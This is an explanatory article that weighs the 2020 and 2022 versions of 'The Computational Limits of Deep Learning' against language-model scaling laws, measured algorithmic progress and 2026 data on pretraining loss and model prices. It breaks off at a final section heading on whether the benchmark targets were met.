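# How Kristjan Greenewald's compute-limits thesis held up against scaling laws and large language models

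## What did the 2020 paper claim, and on what evidence?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program called a neural network learns a task from examples. In July 2020, Thompson, Greenewald and two colleagues released a preprint, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They argued that progress in the field had depended heavily on increases in computing power, and that the computing power needed for further progress would soon be prohibitively expensive. They then wrote a shorter article for general readers, *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, which IEEE Spectrum put online in September 2021. The article uses the 2020 numbers. In 2022 they revised the preprint with more data, and nearly all the numbers changed.

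First author Neil Thompson works at MIT, in the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and the Initiative on the Digital Economy. Second author Kristjan Greenewald wrote the paper at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, and IBM lists him as a senior research scientist and manager for statistical methods for large language models. Keeheon Lee was at Yonsei University in Seoul and Gabriel Manso at the University of Brasília. Greenewald does not appear to have published his own reassessment, so the later statements on the thesis come from Thompson and Manso. Manso was presenting the findings as an MIT doctoral student in 2024 (Computing Community Consortium, 2024).

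A neural network is a long series of additions and multiplications. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that series, and training sets them. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The 2020 paper uses gigaflops, or billions of FLOP. Researchers compare models by scoring them on a benchmark, a fixed test. The most important benchmark here is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories with about 1.2 million images for training. A model's top-1 error is the share of test images for which its first guess is wrong.

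The paper's concern about cost stems from how the field increased its compute. From 2012 to 2019, the compute used by the largest systems grew about tenfold a year. Moving from ordinary processors to graphics chips (GPUs) had given a total speed-up of about 35 times, so most of the growth came from running more chips for longer. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, trained on two GPUs for five to six days. NoisyStudent, the best ImageNet model when the paper appeared, trained on roughly 1,000 of Google's specialised chips for six days. When compute grows this way, its cost rises about as fast.

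### The argument from theory

Thompson and colleagues first gave a reason to expect deep learning to require a lot of computation in principle. Statistical learning theory implies that the typical error of a prediction falls, at best, in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. If performance is defined as one divided by the error, improving it by a factor of k therefore requires at least k² times as many examples.

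The number of parameters has to rise as well. Deep learning works with overparameterized networks, which have more parameters than there are examples to train them on. NoisyStudent had 480 million parameters for ImageNet's 1.2 million images. Classical statistics predicts that such a model will memorise the accidents of its data and do badly on anything new, but the usual training procedure, which adjusts the parameters in many small steps, turns out to hold this tendency in check. If the network is to stay overparameterized as the data grow by k², the parameters must also grow by k². The cost of training scales with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples, and the result is

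compute ∝ parameters × examples ∝ k² × k² = k⁴.

A tenfold improvement would therefore need at least 10,000 times the compute.

The 2020 version uses a simulation to show why flexible models need more data and computation. The authors generated data from a formula in which only 10 of 1,000 candidate variables mattered, then fitted several statistical models to it. To reach a certain accuracy, a model with exactly the right 10 variables needed 15 observations, while a model with all 1,000 needed 1,500. Regularization, a penalty that discourages the model from using unnecessary variables, cut the larger number to 175. It reduced computation much less, because the computer still had to estimate 1,000 quantities. An "expert" model with nine right variables and one wrong one learned quickly but then stopped improving, and with enough data the large regularized model overtook it. By this analogy,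 deep learning resembles the large regularized model, and the flexibility that makes it accurate is also why it needs so much computation.

The fourth power is a lower bound, which the paper presents as a back-of-the-envelope estimate. The loosest step in the argument is the one from data to parameters. The network in the paper's example has 400 parameters per image, so it would still be overparameterized if its designers used a hundred times as many images without enlarging it. If the data keeps growing, the parameters must eventually keep pace, but the argument does not establish how fast they have to grow over the range that existing models cover. The theory also concerns the average size of a numerical error, whereas an ImageNet answer is either right or wrong. The 2020 version connects the two by noting that both measures average over test cases. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues'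 2022 revision of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* cites a theorem that extends the 1/√n rate to most of the loss functions that developers use in training, including cross-entropy, the standard one for language models.

### The data and the regressions

To find out how much compute improvements had required in practice, Thompson and colleagues collected 1,058 papers for the 2020 version. These covered image classification, object detection, question answering, machine translation and named-entity recognition (picking out the names of people, places and organisations in a text). The 2022 revision draws on 1,527 papers and a few more tasks. Most of the papers were of little use because their authors had not reported how much compute they used. Of the 785 models in the 2022 collection, the team could work out the number of operations for 91 and estimate compute from the hardware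 for 114. They could do both for only 11 models.

"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" uses only benchmarks with exact right and wrong answers, so that error rates are precise. The 2022 revision states that this rule excludes generative models of language and audio. The paper's thesis about deep learning in general therefore rests on image classifiers and some older language tasks, not on GPT-style systems.

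The paper measures compute in two ways, and the second differs between versions. "Hardware burden" is the number of processors multiplied by their rated speed and the time they ran. It is the less precise measure, because chips differ in how much of their rated speed a program can use. The other measure counts the operations in the network itself. The 2020 version counts the operations in a single pass, which means running one image through the network once. The 2022 version multiplies this by the number of passes in all of training, including pre-training, and calls the total "network operations". Only the 2022 count is compute in the sense defined above.

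The statistical method is simple. The authors fitted the equation

log(1/error) = α + β · log(compute)

to the published models. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, this is a straight line, and it corresponds to a power law: compute grows as performance to the power a, where a = 1/β. Halving the error then takes 2 to the power a times as much compute.

For ImageNet, the 2020 version estimated a β of 0.11 from 51 models, which implies an exponent of 9, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 13.9. Compute explained 43% of the variance in error. With an exponent of 9, halving the error takes about 500 times as much compute, though the confidence interval corresponds to a range from 128 to about 15,000 times.

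In the 2022 revision, 80 models gave an exponent of 12.1, with an interval from 10.6 to 14.1, and compute explained 71% of the variance. The revision's text uses a rounded slope, which gives an exponent of 12.5 and the conclusion that halving the error takes more than 5,000 times as much compute. The unrounded exponent gives about 4,400. The 2020 exponent of 9 describes how much larger the networks had become per image and leaves out longer training on more data, so we would expect it to be lower. The rise from 9 to 12 therefore does not show that scaling had become harder in two years.

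The relation held up under several checks. Fitting the line to the best models at each level of compute, instead of to the average model, gave an exponent of 11 in 2020 and 11.9 in 2022. Adding the calendar year to the equation, as a proxy for better algorithms, did not weaken the dependence on compute in either version. But these checks do not show that the correlation is a law, because the researchers who built the models changed the design, the data and the compute together, and a regression on 51 or 80 of their results cannot fully separate the three. Greenewald and his co-authors consider this mixture a strength because it lets them measure the progress of a whole field, and in 2022 they defended that choice against studies that scale a single design up or down.

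The evidence outside ImageNet is thinner. Too few papers reported operations, so the estimates use hardware burden instead. In 2020 this gave an exponent of 7.7 for question answering and around 50 for object detection, named-entity recognition and English-to-French translation. In 2022 the exponents were 10.5 for question answering, 16.0 for object detection and 37.2 for named-entity recognition, the last with an interval from 20.4 to 200. There was no longer a figure for translation. The exponent is the reciprocal of a very small slope, β, so such swings are to be expected. A β of 0.02 means an exponent of 50, and a β of 0.03 means 33. The data for these tasks support the claim that better models used much more compute, but not any particular exponent.

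### The forecast

Thompson and colleagues extended their fitted lines to error rates that no model had yet reached. For ImageNet they chose targets of 5% and 1%. The best model had an error rate of 11.5% in the 2020 version of the paper and 9% in the 2022 version. They made each forecast twice, once with a power law and once with an exponential curve, on which every equal step in performance multiplies the compute by the same factor. The power law fitted somewhat better overall, but the data did not rule out the exponential. They converted compute into dollars and carbon dioxide using the prices and emissions of existing hardware.

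| Forecast for 5% ImageNet error | Compute (FLOP) | Cost of training | Carbon dioxide (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 version, power law | 10²⁸ | $100 billion | 10¹⁰ |
| 2020 version, exponential | 10³⁶ | $10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ |
| 2022 version, power law | 10²⁶ | $1 billion | 10⁸ |
| 2022 version, exponential | 10³⁰ | $10¹⁴ | 10¹³ |

Reaching the 1% target would cost $10²⁰ under the 2020 power law, which Synced (2020) reported as "US$100 quintillion." The 2022 power law gives $10¹⁶.

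The IEEE Spectrum article put the first row of the table in concrete terms. It said that extending the recent trend in error rates might suggest that the best systems would reach a 5% error rate by 2025. Training such a system would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

The article's $100 billion figure rests on an exponent of 14, not on the ninth power mentioned shortly before it. Going from 11.5% to 5% is an improvement by a factor of 2.3, and the 2020 paper says that this step needs 100,000 times more compute, which is about 2.3 to the 14th power. The ninth power of 2.3 is only about 1,800. The exponent of 14 is the paper's result for ImageNet from a regression on hardware burden across 13 models. With an exponent of 9 and the paper's starting cost of about $1 million, the bill would have been billions of dollars instead of a hundred billion,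 although the ninth power measures single passes and so isn't strictly the right one for a training bill.

This also explains why the forecast in the table fell a hundredfold between 2020 and 2022 even though the headline exponent rose. The 2022 forecast again follows the hardware-burden exponent, which had dropped from about 14 to 10.8, and it starts from a better model, so cutting error from 9% to 5% takes 567 times more compute. The new exponent is based on 104 observations, up from 13, though the revision's inventory includes only 36 ImageNet models with hardware figures.

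The forecast is therefore far less certain than its round numbers make it look. Two years of new data changed the power-law estimate by a factor of 100, and the choice of curve changes the 2022 estimate by a factor of 10,000 in compute and 100,000 in dollars. Greenewald and his co-authors conceded in the article that their predictions were not precise, but argued that precision was unnecessary for results this large.

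### The thesis

In both versions of the preprint, Thompson and colleagues wrote that they did not expect the field to reach the forecast levels of compute, because the costs would be prohibitive. They used the forecasts to show how large a gain in efficiency the targets would require. They described what would happen instead most plainly in the article, where they wrote that researchers would either find more efficient ways to solve the problems, or "they will abandon working on these problems and progress will languish."

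The claim is therefore conditional. If error keeps falling with compute at the measured rate, and neither hardware nor algorithms improve enough to compensate, the compute needed for the next milestones becomes unaffordable, and the field must change its methods or slow down. The later version makes the condition a little more explicit. In 2020 the authors wrote that deep learning could not hit the targets "along current trends", and in 2022 that it could not do so "without substantial efficiency improvements". Both versions say that the limits will constrain progress "soon", without giving a date. The year 2025 in the article is when the trend in error rates would cross 5%, and the authors did not predict that progress would stop then. Some summaries were blunter. MIT CSAIL's own notice of the work, *The computational limits of deep learning*, summarizes the argument as being that deep learning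 "is reaching its computational limits".

In theory, the computation required could grow as slowly as the fourth power of performance. The measured exponents were far higher, so Greenewald and his co-authors thought that much better algorithms might remain to be found. They considered specialised chips, methods for shrinking trained networks, automated searches for efficient designs, and hybrids of neural networks with hand-built symbolic reasoning, and judged that none had yet delivered large enough gains. Methods for shrinking networks had cut computation by factors of two to eight in the cases they cited, but mostly for running a finished model, which doesn't reduce the computation needed to train it. Without a breakthrough in algorithms or hardware, they expected the field to return to models in which human experts specify what the computer should learn.

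Their choice between efficiency and stagnation leaves out the possibility that developers would simply pay for more computing power. They thought they had grounds to set this aside. They cited OpenAI, which had spent more than $4 million training its language model GPT-3, found a mistake in the work, and left it in because a second run would have cost too much. But their main reason was the size of the forecast bill, which differs between the two versions of the paper. A bill of $100 billion for one image classifier would have deterred any company in 2020, but the 2022 revision's power-law figure of $1 billion is a much weaker reason to assume that nobody would pay.

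## Do the scaling laws for language models agree with it?

In July 2020 Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, criticized the preprint in a comment on the Alignment Forum thread *Preprint: The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. He wrote that the paper tried to estimate how performance scales with compute but ignored a whole literature of controlled experiments on the question in favor of "grabbing random datapoints from the overall literature." He listed a dozen such studies. Another reader later objected that the paper does discuss them. Branwen answered that he had criticized the first version, and that the discussion first appeared in the 2022 revision. He was not impressed by the revision either, though he granted that it at least acknowledged the earlier research and tried to defend a very different approach.

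Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to the results of training experiments. They train many versions of one network design, changing only the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute. Two of these laws matter most for language models, and the first came out six months before the preprint.

### The two laws

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that if a developer divides compute well between model size and data, the loss follows

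L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050,

where C is compute and C₀ is a fitted constant. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The trend showed no sign of bending at the upper end of their data, but they noted that it would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

They also calculated that, with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. The large models of the next two years fit this pattern. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

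Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that such models were far too big for their data. They trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and the data become, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and for finite data, and together they make up the reducible loss. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, and the best use of a budget is the N and D that give the lowest loss for that product. By this reckoning parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.

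The team tested the result by training a model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher but had only 70 billion parameters. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60%.

Later researchers corrected both fits. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) simulated results with the Chinchilla formula. Like Kaplan's team, they used only small models and left the parameters that encode the vocabulary out of the count. Their fit to these results produced nearly the same recommendation as Kaplan's. Hoffmann and colleagues had pointed to another cause, which was that Kaplan's team adjusted the size of the training steps on the same schedule whatever the length of the run. This made short runs look worse than they needed to.

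The problem with the Chinchilla formula arose because the original fitting program stopped too early. The formula therefore implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colors in a published graph and fitted them again. Their corrected formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter. It raises E from 1.69 to 1.82 and β from 0.28 to 0.37, and leaves α at about 0.35.

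### The exponents on one scale

All of these results convert into a compute exponent. On Kaplan's curve the exponent is 1/0.050, or 20, so halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. On the Chinchilla curve only the reducible loss can keep halving, and halving it means halving both penalties. With the corrected values, this takes 7.3 times as many parameters and 6.7 times as many tokens, so 49 times as much compute. With the original values, it takes about 90 times as much.

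| Result | What halves | Compute exponent | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, theoretical minimum | average error | 4 | 16× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected Chinchilla law | reducible loss | 5.6 | 49× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original Chinchilla law | reducible loss | 6.5 | about 90× |
| Thompson and colleagues, ImageNet, 2020 version | error rate | 9 | about 500× |
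| Thompson and colleagues, ImageNet, 2022 version | error rate | 12.1 | about 4,400× |
| Kaplan and colleagues | total loss | 20 | about 1,000,000× |

The ImageNet figures lie between the two language laws, but error rate, total loss and reducible loss are different quantities, and a smaller exponent does not always mean cheaper progress. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, write the Chinchilla law in terms of compute alone:

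L = 1070 · C^−0.155 + 1.7.

At 10²⁴ FLOP this gives a loss of about 1.90, and at 10²⁶ FLOP about 1.80. This hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible part of the loss, from 0.20 to 0.10, but lowers the total by only about 5%, compared with 21% on Kaplan's curve. A millionfold increase would halve the total loss on Kaplan's curve, but no amount of compute could halve a loss of 1.90 on the Chinchilla curve, because its floor is 1.7.

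The ImageNet regressions have no error floor either. If some errors cannot be removed, for example because the labels are wrong or ambiguous, the fitted line flattens and the exponent comes out too high. Gundlach and colleagues quote a law for one family of image classifiers with a floor of 9% error. The error above that floor has a compute exponent of just under 3. Much of the gap between the exponents of 12 for images and 6 for text may therefore come from the missing floor.

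In their 2022 revision, Thompson and colleagues wrote that their results "notionally agree" with the power laws from the language experiments. The results do agree on the general shape, since in every row of the table each further halving multiplies the compute by the same large factor. Branwen was right that the first version should have dealt with this literature, but the experiments support its premise that returns to compute diminish steeply, though not its particular exponents.

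### Are large language models overparameterized?

Large language models do not fit the paper's assumption that a network has more parameters than training examples. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens for every parameter. Even GPT-3, which came out shortly before the preprint, was trained on more tokens than it had parameters. Developers have since used even more tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run.

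The conclusion that compute grows as the square of the data still holds. In the estimates by Hoffmann and colleagues, the best model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. With 10 billion parameters it needs 205 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is ten times the data and a hundred times the compute. But the reason differs from the paper's. In a language model the parameters grow with the data because a model that is too small gains less and less from more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant because the exponents α and β are nearly equal. That near-equality was measured in these models and doesn't follow from the theory of overparameterization. Under Kaplan's allocation, which increases the data more slowly, compute would have risen as almost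 the fourth power of the data.

The paper's other premise, that error can fall no faster than 1/√n, corresponds to a data exponent of 0.5, compared with 0.37 in the corrected Chinchilla law. If the bound applies to reducible loss, language models already scale fairly close to it, with a compute exponent of 5.6 against a minimum of 4. The gap between theory and measurement, which the paper gives as a reason to hope for much better algorithms, is therefore much narrower for language models. That leaves less room for a better exponent, though a new method could still cut the compute by a constant factor.

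### Scaling up and scaling down

In the 2022 revision, Thompson and colleagues argued that studies of a single design can mislead. Such a study often starts from a good model and trains smaller versions of it. If the small versions are very bad, the line from small to large is steep, and the design seems to gain a lot from compute. Their extreme example was a model that becomes useless if its training run is one FLOP shorter. It would appear to scale very well only because it breaks when given less compute.

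Their real example was NASNet, a family of image classifiers with a reported compute exponent of 5.3. Extrapolating that trend to the compute of XCiT-L24, one of the largest vision models, gives an error rate of 6.85%, more than two percentage points lower than that of the best model at the time. NASNets were not beating the best models, so the authors inferred that the family does not scale up as its exponent implies. They put more trust in EfficientNet, another family of classifiers, because it stayed near the best known results at every level of compute. Its exponent was 12.3, compared with 12.2 for the field as a whole on the same measure.

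The warning is reasonable, but the NASNet case is weak evidence for it. The revision does not cite any NASNet trained at that scale that fell short, so the result may be missing only because nobody tried. A better test is to fit the line on small models, write down a prediction for a large one, and then train it.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the irreducible loss, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results, and the prediction was highly accurate. Chinchilla had been a similar test on a smaller scale. In one of the three methods used to design it, the largest runs used about 190 times less compute than Chinchilla did. For language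 models, at least, curves fitted to small runs do predict the loss of much larger ones, so a developer can roughly estimate a model's loss before committing a very large budget to it.

OpenAI's successful prediction covered only the loss of its own method on its own code, so it could not have revealed whether a different method would do better. Kaplan's law illustrates the danger of studying a single method. In their revision, Thompson and colleagues complained that Kaplan's team had studied only models trained with one optimizer, and that such experiments miss whatever the researchers do not think of trying. The team had actually missed the effects of the training schedule and the balance between parameters and data, and several companies built oversized models before DeepMind noticed. Thompson and colleagues were right that a study of one design cannot measure the progress of a field, but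 their own data left out generative language models, so they had no field-wide exponent to compare with the language laws.

### Do small gains in loss mean small gains in ability?

If a hundred times the compute lowers the loss only from 1.90 to 1.80, large language models may already have run into the limits that Thompson and Greenewald's team described, depending on how much difference a 0.10 drop in loss makes in practice.

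Thompson's later work with Hans Gundlach and Jayson Lynch, both also at MIT, takes the pessimistic view. Their *Meek Models* paper compares two developers who start out with the same $1,000 training budget. The leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year, while the "meek" developer goes on spending $1,000. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4 times a year and algorithms that improve 2.8 times a year. Feeding these rates into the Chinchilla law gives the gap in loss between them:

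gap = A(g_alg · g_h)^(−αt) · C₀^−α − A(g_alg · g_h · g_i)^(−αt) · C₀^−α,

where C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, t is time in years, the g's are the yearly growth factors for algorithms, hardware and the leader's spending, A is 1070 and α is 0.155. The gap starts at zero and peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is down to about 0.09, although the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much. Both developers are approaching the same floor, and the leader has less and less left to gain. With an exponent close to Kaplan's, the peak comes after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the abilities of cheap and expensive models will converge.

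They fitted an S-shaped curve to MMLU scores to translate loss into ability, and found the same rise and fall in the leader's advantage. The advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. Among real models, those that are cheap to run have been catching up with the best ones. The paper describes the data on models that are cheap to train as inconclusive, and the gap there looks constant or even growing.

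Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assumed that a developer with $1,000 gets the same yearly gain from algorithms as the leader. A later paper they wrote with others has put that in doubt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the most important algorithmic improvements save more compute at larger scales. If so, the smaller developer gains less each year than the leader, and convergence would take longer.

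*Meek Models* states a more basic reservation about its own argument. Its model covers systems that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, and it may not hold for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good outputs, or for training on data that models generate. The paper adds that a tiny difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability. For example, few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict those few.

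In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that bear on both points. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that progress in predicting text is key to understanding the advance of AI. OpenAI has tracked its models' loss on its own unpublished code since GPT-3.5. That loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and the models began to solve open problems in mathematics once it had fallen to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A fall of less than a quarter separates an early chatbot from a system that can do original mathematics. These losses were measured on code, so they can't be compared directly with the 1.90 and 1.80 above, but they make it hard to argue that small changes in loss mean little for ability.

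Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports from the same post. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149).

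Outside measurements are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's own capabilities index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The convergence that *Meek Models* predicts may still hold for pretraining, but a model's capabilities no longer depend on pretraining alone.

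Progress still depends on compute. Reinforcement learning uses compute too, and Kaplan warned that developers would put more of their effort into scaling it up if they agreed to limit pretraining loss. The Chinchilla law does not include the compute used for reinforcement learning or the ability it adds.

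## Did better algorithms close the gap, and were the benchmark targets met?

In the 2022 version of the paper, Thompson and colleagues estimated that cutting the ImageNet error rate from 9% to 5% would take 567 times more compute. They wrote that hardware, algorithms and other improvements would together have to deliver at least that large a gain to reach the target economically. To estimate how fast algorithms were improving, they added the calendar year to their regression and found that three years of new methods were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, or about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, algorithms alone would deliver a 567-fold gain in a little over eight years, by about 2030.

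That sum is probably too generous. The 567 comes from a regression that leaves out the calendar year. Models that used more compute were usually newer as well, so the fitted line already credits compute with some of the benefit of better methods, and adding those methods again counts them twice. In the regression that separates the two, the compute exponent rises from 12.1 to 15.5, and the error at a fixed amount of compute falls by about 5% a year. Going from 9% to 5% on better algorithms alone would then take between eleven and twelve years. (This regression counts network operations and the 567 rests on hardware burden, so the comparison is rough.)

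### How fast have algorithms improved?

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how much compute later networks needed to reach a fixed level of performance. By 2019, a network could match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet with 44 times less training compute than AlexNet had used in 2012. This is a clean comparison, but AlexNet's accuracy was far behind the best by then. In the 2020 version of their preprint, Thompson and colleagues cited this work and warned that such gains might apply mostly to performance below the cutting edge.

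Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision*, fitted a formula based on the scaling laws to ImageNet results at many levels of accuracy. They found that new methods halved the compute needed for a given error rate every nine months, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 4 to 25 months. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), including Thompson, estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models, which adds up to a gain of roughly 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

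| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Years for a 567-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet, at AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | 12 |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2022 version | ImageNet | 2.2× | 8 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet | 2.5× | 7 |
| Ho and colleagues | language models | 2.8× | 6 |

Hardware is also getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Combined with Erdil and Besiroglu's rate of algorithmic progress, this would cut the cost of a model with 5% error 567-fold in just under five years, or by early 2027, although their confidence interval allows anything from two and a half to nearly nine years. In the 2020 version of the paper, the required gain was 100,000-fold, which would take almost nine years at the same rates. So efficiency has been improving at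 about the pace that the 2022 forecast required, provided that the gains apply to the best models and don't depend on more compute.

### Do the gains depend on scale?

In a 2025 paper on the origin of algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues in Thompson's group at MIT tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They ran ablations on a small Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, replacing modern components with older ones and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, the standard design for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including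 published estimates for inventions the group did not test, such as better training data, brings the total at this scale to a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Their explanation is that some inventions save a larger fraction of compute at larger scales. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and compared how fast the two improved. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. The components that developers added to the Transformer after 2017 saved about the same fraction at every scale.

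Gundlach and colleagues then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. At that scale, the Transformer has a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM. The Chinchilla rebalancing of parameters and data contributes a further factor of 3.7 and everything else a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The Transformer and the rebalancing account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of algorithmic progress may be worth only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give.

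Greenewald and his co-authors raised this possibility in 2020, writing that algorithmic improvement might itself require "complementary increases in computing power." The later experiments support them. The paper presented efficiency as the alternative to ever more compute, but these results indicate that efficiency partly depends on compute. If a new design improves efficiency 8 times on a small run and 352 times on a large one, a field that can no longer afford larger runs loses much of what it would have gained from better algorithms. It may also fail to find those algorithms, because a method that works well at scale can look unremarkable in a small test.

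The 352-fold figure is a very long extrapolation, though, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Because the advantage grows as a power of compute, a small error in the measured slopes becomes a large error in the multiplier at 10²² FLOP. When the group varied the difference in slopes by 25% in either direction, the two main changes still made up most of the total, but the multipliers are sensitive to how well LSTMs scale. LSTMs may look worse than they are, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs.

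The MIT group also ran no experiments on training data, which may matter more than they assumed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year. Patel and Han measured these gains with scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, which are noisier than loss, but their results suggest that developers with small budgets have gained more than the ablations imply.

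Scale dependence also makes past rates a poor guide to future ones. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only part of the network for each token. The efficiency advantage of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two against ordinary Transformers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this matters less inside AI companies. He guesses that they measure their progress every few months, against a recent baseline and at a similar scale. He has asked them to publish the data that would settle the question.

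### What happened in 2026?

OpenAI's published losses began falling much faster in early 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Under a scaling law, each further reduction takes more compute than the last, so steady growth in compute and steady progress in algorithms should have produced a slowdown.

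The losses alone don't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who believes that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. A pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, instead suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, that a model from around March 2026 then combined two years of research, and that larger runs followed on computing power that had been available for some time. If this is right, much of the acceleration was catching up, and the average over several years is a better guide to the underlying pace. The steeper line covers less than a year in any case.

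Prices have fallen even faster. Roodman (2026) estimated for Epoch AI in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. A summary of the work, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

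But these are prices for using a finished model, and the 2020 thesis was about the compute needed to train one. The two can move in opposite directions, for example when a developer trains a small model on extra text to make it cheaper to run. Profit margins also affect prices. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up.

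The rate also depends on which price one measures. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted index from the posted prices of 3,208 models. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, so prices roughly halved annually. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Both measures track the price of an existing ability, which is weak evidence about the cost of training a model to reach a new one, as the benchmark targets required.

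### Were the targets met?

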